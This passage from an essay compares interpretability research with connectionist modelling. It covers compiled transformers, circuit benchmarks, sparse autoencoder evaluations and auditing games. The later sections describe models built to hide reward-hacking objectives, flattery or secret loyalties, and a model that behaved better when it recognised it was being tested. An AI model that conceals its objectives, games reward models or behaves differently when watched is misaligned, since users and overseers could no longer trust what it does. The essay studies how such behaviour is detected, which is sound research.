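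Magnuson and colleagues complained in 2003 that their critics needed several separate explanations for what feedback alone could explain. The complaint is fair, although the critics did test their explanations. Luthra and colleagues counted about 60% of published results as positive, but they admit that other failures may have gone unpublished. The evidence seems to favour feedback but doesn't settle the matter. Even conclusive evidence for feedback would support any model that includes it, not the particular units and connections of TRACE.

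### Healthy readers make patients' errors

Hinton and Shallice already knew what errors patients with deep dyslexia made when they damaged a network to reproduce them. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* (McLeod, Shallice and Plaut, 2000) extended the explanation to people without brain injuries. If the errors come from attractors, healthy readers should also make them when a word is hard to see, because a poor image, like damage, puts the network in a state that settles into the wrong attractor.

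Healthy readers made both visual and semantic errors when words were degraded, and so did an undamaged network given degraded input. The semantic errors are the surprising ones, because someone who can't make out the word "cat" would seem to have no way of knowing that it is close in meaning to "dog". *Connectionist modelling of word recognition* (McLeod, Plaut and Shallice, 2001) called the pattern paradoxical and attributed it to attractors.

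The result makes it less likely that the network matched patients only because its designers had chosen the right kind of damage. It is weaker evidence for attractors in particular, because Blanc and colleagues got the same mixture of errors by damaging a network without them. Degrading the input to that simpler network would be a useful control.

### Networks with a known program inside

Interpretability researchers can build a network to carry out a known program, then test whether their methods find it. PDP modellers had no such test for their explanations of the past tense, because they did not already know how any child formed it.

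*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language in which some instructions work on each token separately, as an MLP does, and others combine information from several tokens, as an attention head does.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", it takes two steps.

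1. An MLP marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

A circuit-finding method should identify this MLP and this head. If it identifies anything else, the researcher knows the result is wrong.

But compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need.

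Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The network for counting x's needed only 6 of its original 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network stored the position as a single number. The training had therefore changed the planted answer, even though it penalised differences from the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues recommended treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

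In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks whose circuits were still known in advance. They swapped corresponding values in the program and the network, and trained the network until both gave the same outputs. They also penalised the network whenever swapping a value outside the planned circuit changed its output, because without this penalty parts outside the circuit contributed to the output. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, including one with a simplified indirect-object circuit.

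Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks, where the correct answers were known. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. If one picked a score for each method at random, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had missed this difference and rated the two about equally.

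A third method, edge attribution patching, did poorly. It estimates the importance of connections from gradients, and these networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they made no mistakes. The low score may reflect how the circuits were planted more than how well the method works on ordinary models. A version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

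Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. The gradient problem is a reason to doubt this. A method that succeeds on the small networks may also fail on a language model, because each small network performs one task and a language model performs many. The planted circuits were not perfectly isolated, since zero ablation of parts outside them could change the answer, though mean ablation could not.

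### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams to find it. The objective was to earn high ratings from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, regardless of what the user wanted. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

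Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and failed. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour.

The teams did not know the answer, so they could not fit an explanation to it, which is the game's great advantage over labelling features or scoring circuits. But the training data contained documents that described the biases, and a team that found those documents had most of the solution. The game also can't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because it had only four teams and always supplied weights and data together.

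In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) and then two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

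An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
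| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's written output. They rely on a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than chat. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

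The autoencoder test was narrow. The tool showed the agent features from one layer on 50 general prompts, and a skilled person might have searched more cleverly. The result of a practical test depends on the investigator as well as the explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn a clue into a guess.

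How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, but most of the tool's benefit disappeared on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem with biases planted in models for clinical tasks. Among models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). A tool that works mainly on models visibly altered by their training may miss an objective that a model acquired gradually.

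### Beating the simple method

A method that finds planted answers may still be worse than a simpler one. In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives on practical tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on a model's ordinary activity with classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features, using 113 data sets. It also made the task harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed in kind from the training data. One might expect features to help in these conditions, since they are supposed to pick out the concepts that matter and leave out the rest.

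For each data set, the researchers chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from the ordinary and autoencoder methods together. Adding the autoencoder methods gave no consistent improvement. This is a fairer test than looking for data sets on which autoencoders win, because they will win on some of the 113 data sets by luck. Simple methods could also expose the badly labelled data and misleading correlations that autoencoders had seemed good at finding.

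AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, used two sizes of Gemma 2 to test both detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. Detection scores work like those for ranking connections, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces much more than it reduces an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5), or 1.

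| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The difference in means is the average activity on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. It takes almost no work, yet it beat the autoencoder on both tasks.

The autoencoder did poorly partly because the researchers had picked each feature by its automatically written description. When they instead used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected the concept, the detection score rose to about 0.92, but steering did not improve.

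In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results. They tried to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones of a kind not in the training examples. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activity was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

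Connectionists had faced a similar problem when three simple measures, including word length and frequency, predicted naming times better than their reading networks did. But the networks at least offered an explanation of reading, which the measures did not. Defenders of autoencoders can make a similar argument, because a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Autoencoders seemed to help in the auditing game but did not help in AuditBench, though both required discovery.

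Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied to the steering results by distinguishing features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions ships without making the model write about ships. When they removed features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench's steering results therefore partly reflected a poor choice of features. The labels are still a poor guide for steering, since someone who relied on a description of what activates a feature would often choose the wrong one.

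### Does a useful explanation have to be true?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should choose problems that matter for making AI safe, measure progress on practical tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones. One reason was that researchers can easily convince themselves that they understand a network when they don't, and a task with a measurable result makes that harder.

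One such task is checking a new model before release. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal representations connected with this recognition and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour in ordinary tests had apparently depended partly on recognising them as tests.

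Anthropic may still have misidentified what the representations stand for. They might instead stand for "this text is fictional" or "something is wrong here", and suppressing them could have had much the same effect. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but someone who wants to predict how the model will behave in a real emergency, where something is wrong and nobody is testing it, needs to know which description is right.

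Useful methods often leave open which mechanism is at work. A probe may detect nearly as many lies from something that merely accompanies them as from the activity that causes them, so its success is weak evidence for either. NETtalk was useful for turning text into speech, but this did not show that people read aloud in the same way.

Failure at a practical task is just as hard to interpret. In AxBench, prompting beat every method that changed a model's internal activity, but prompting doesn't show how the network works. The features a method finds could be the ones the model uses and still be a poor way to control it. Losing to a simple baseline shows that a method isn't the best tool for the task, but it doesn't show whether the method's description of the network is correct.

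Practical success supports an explanation when the task would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed such a test when they used it to find the long lists that fooled the model. Auditors could apply the same kind of test. If they think a model flatters users to get high scores from a reward model, they should be able to predict which new situations will bring out the flattery and which will not. A rival explanation, such as a simple habit of agreeing with people, would predict different ones.
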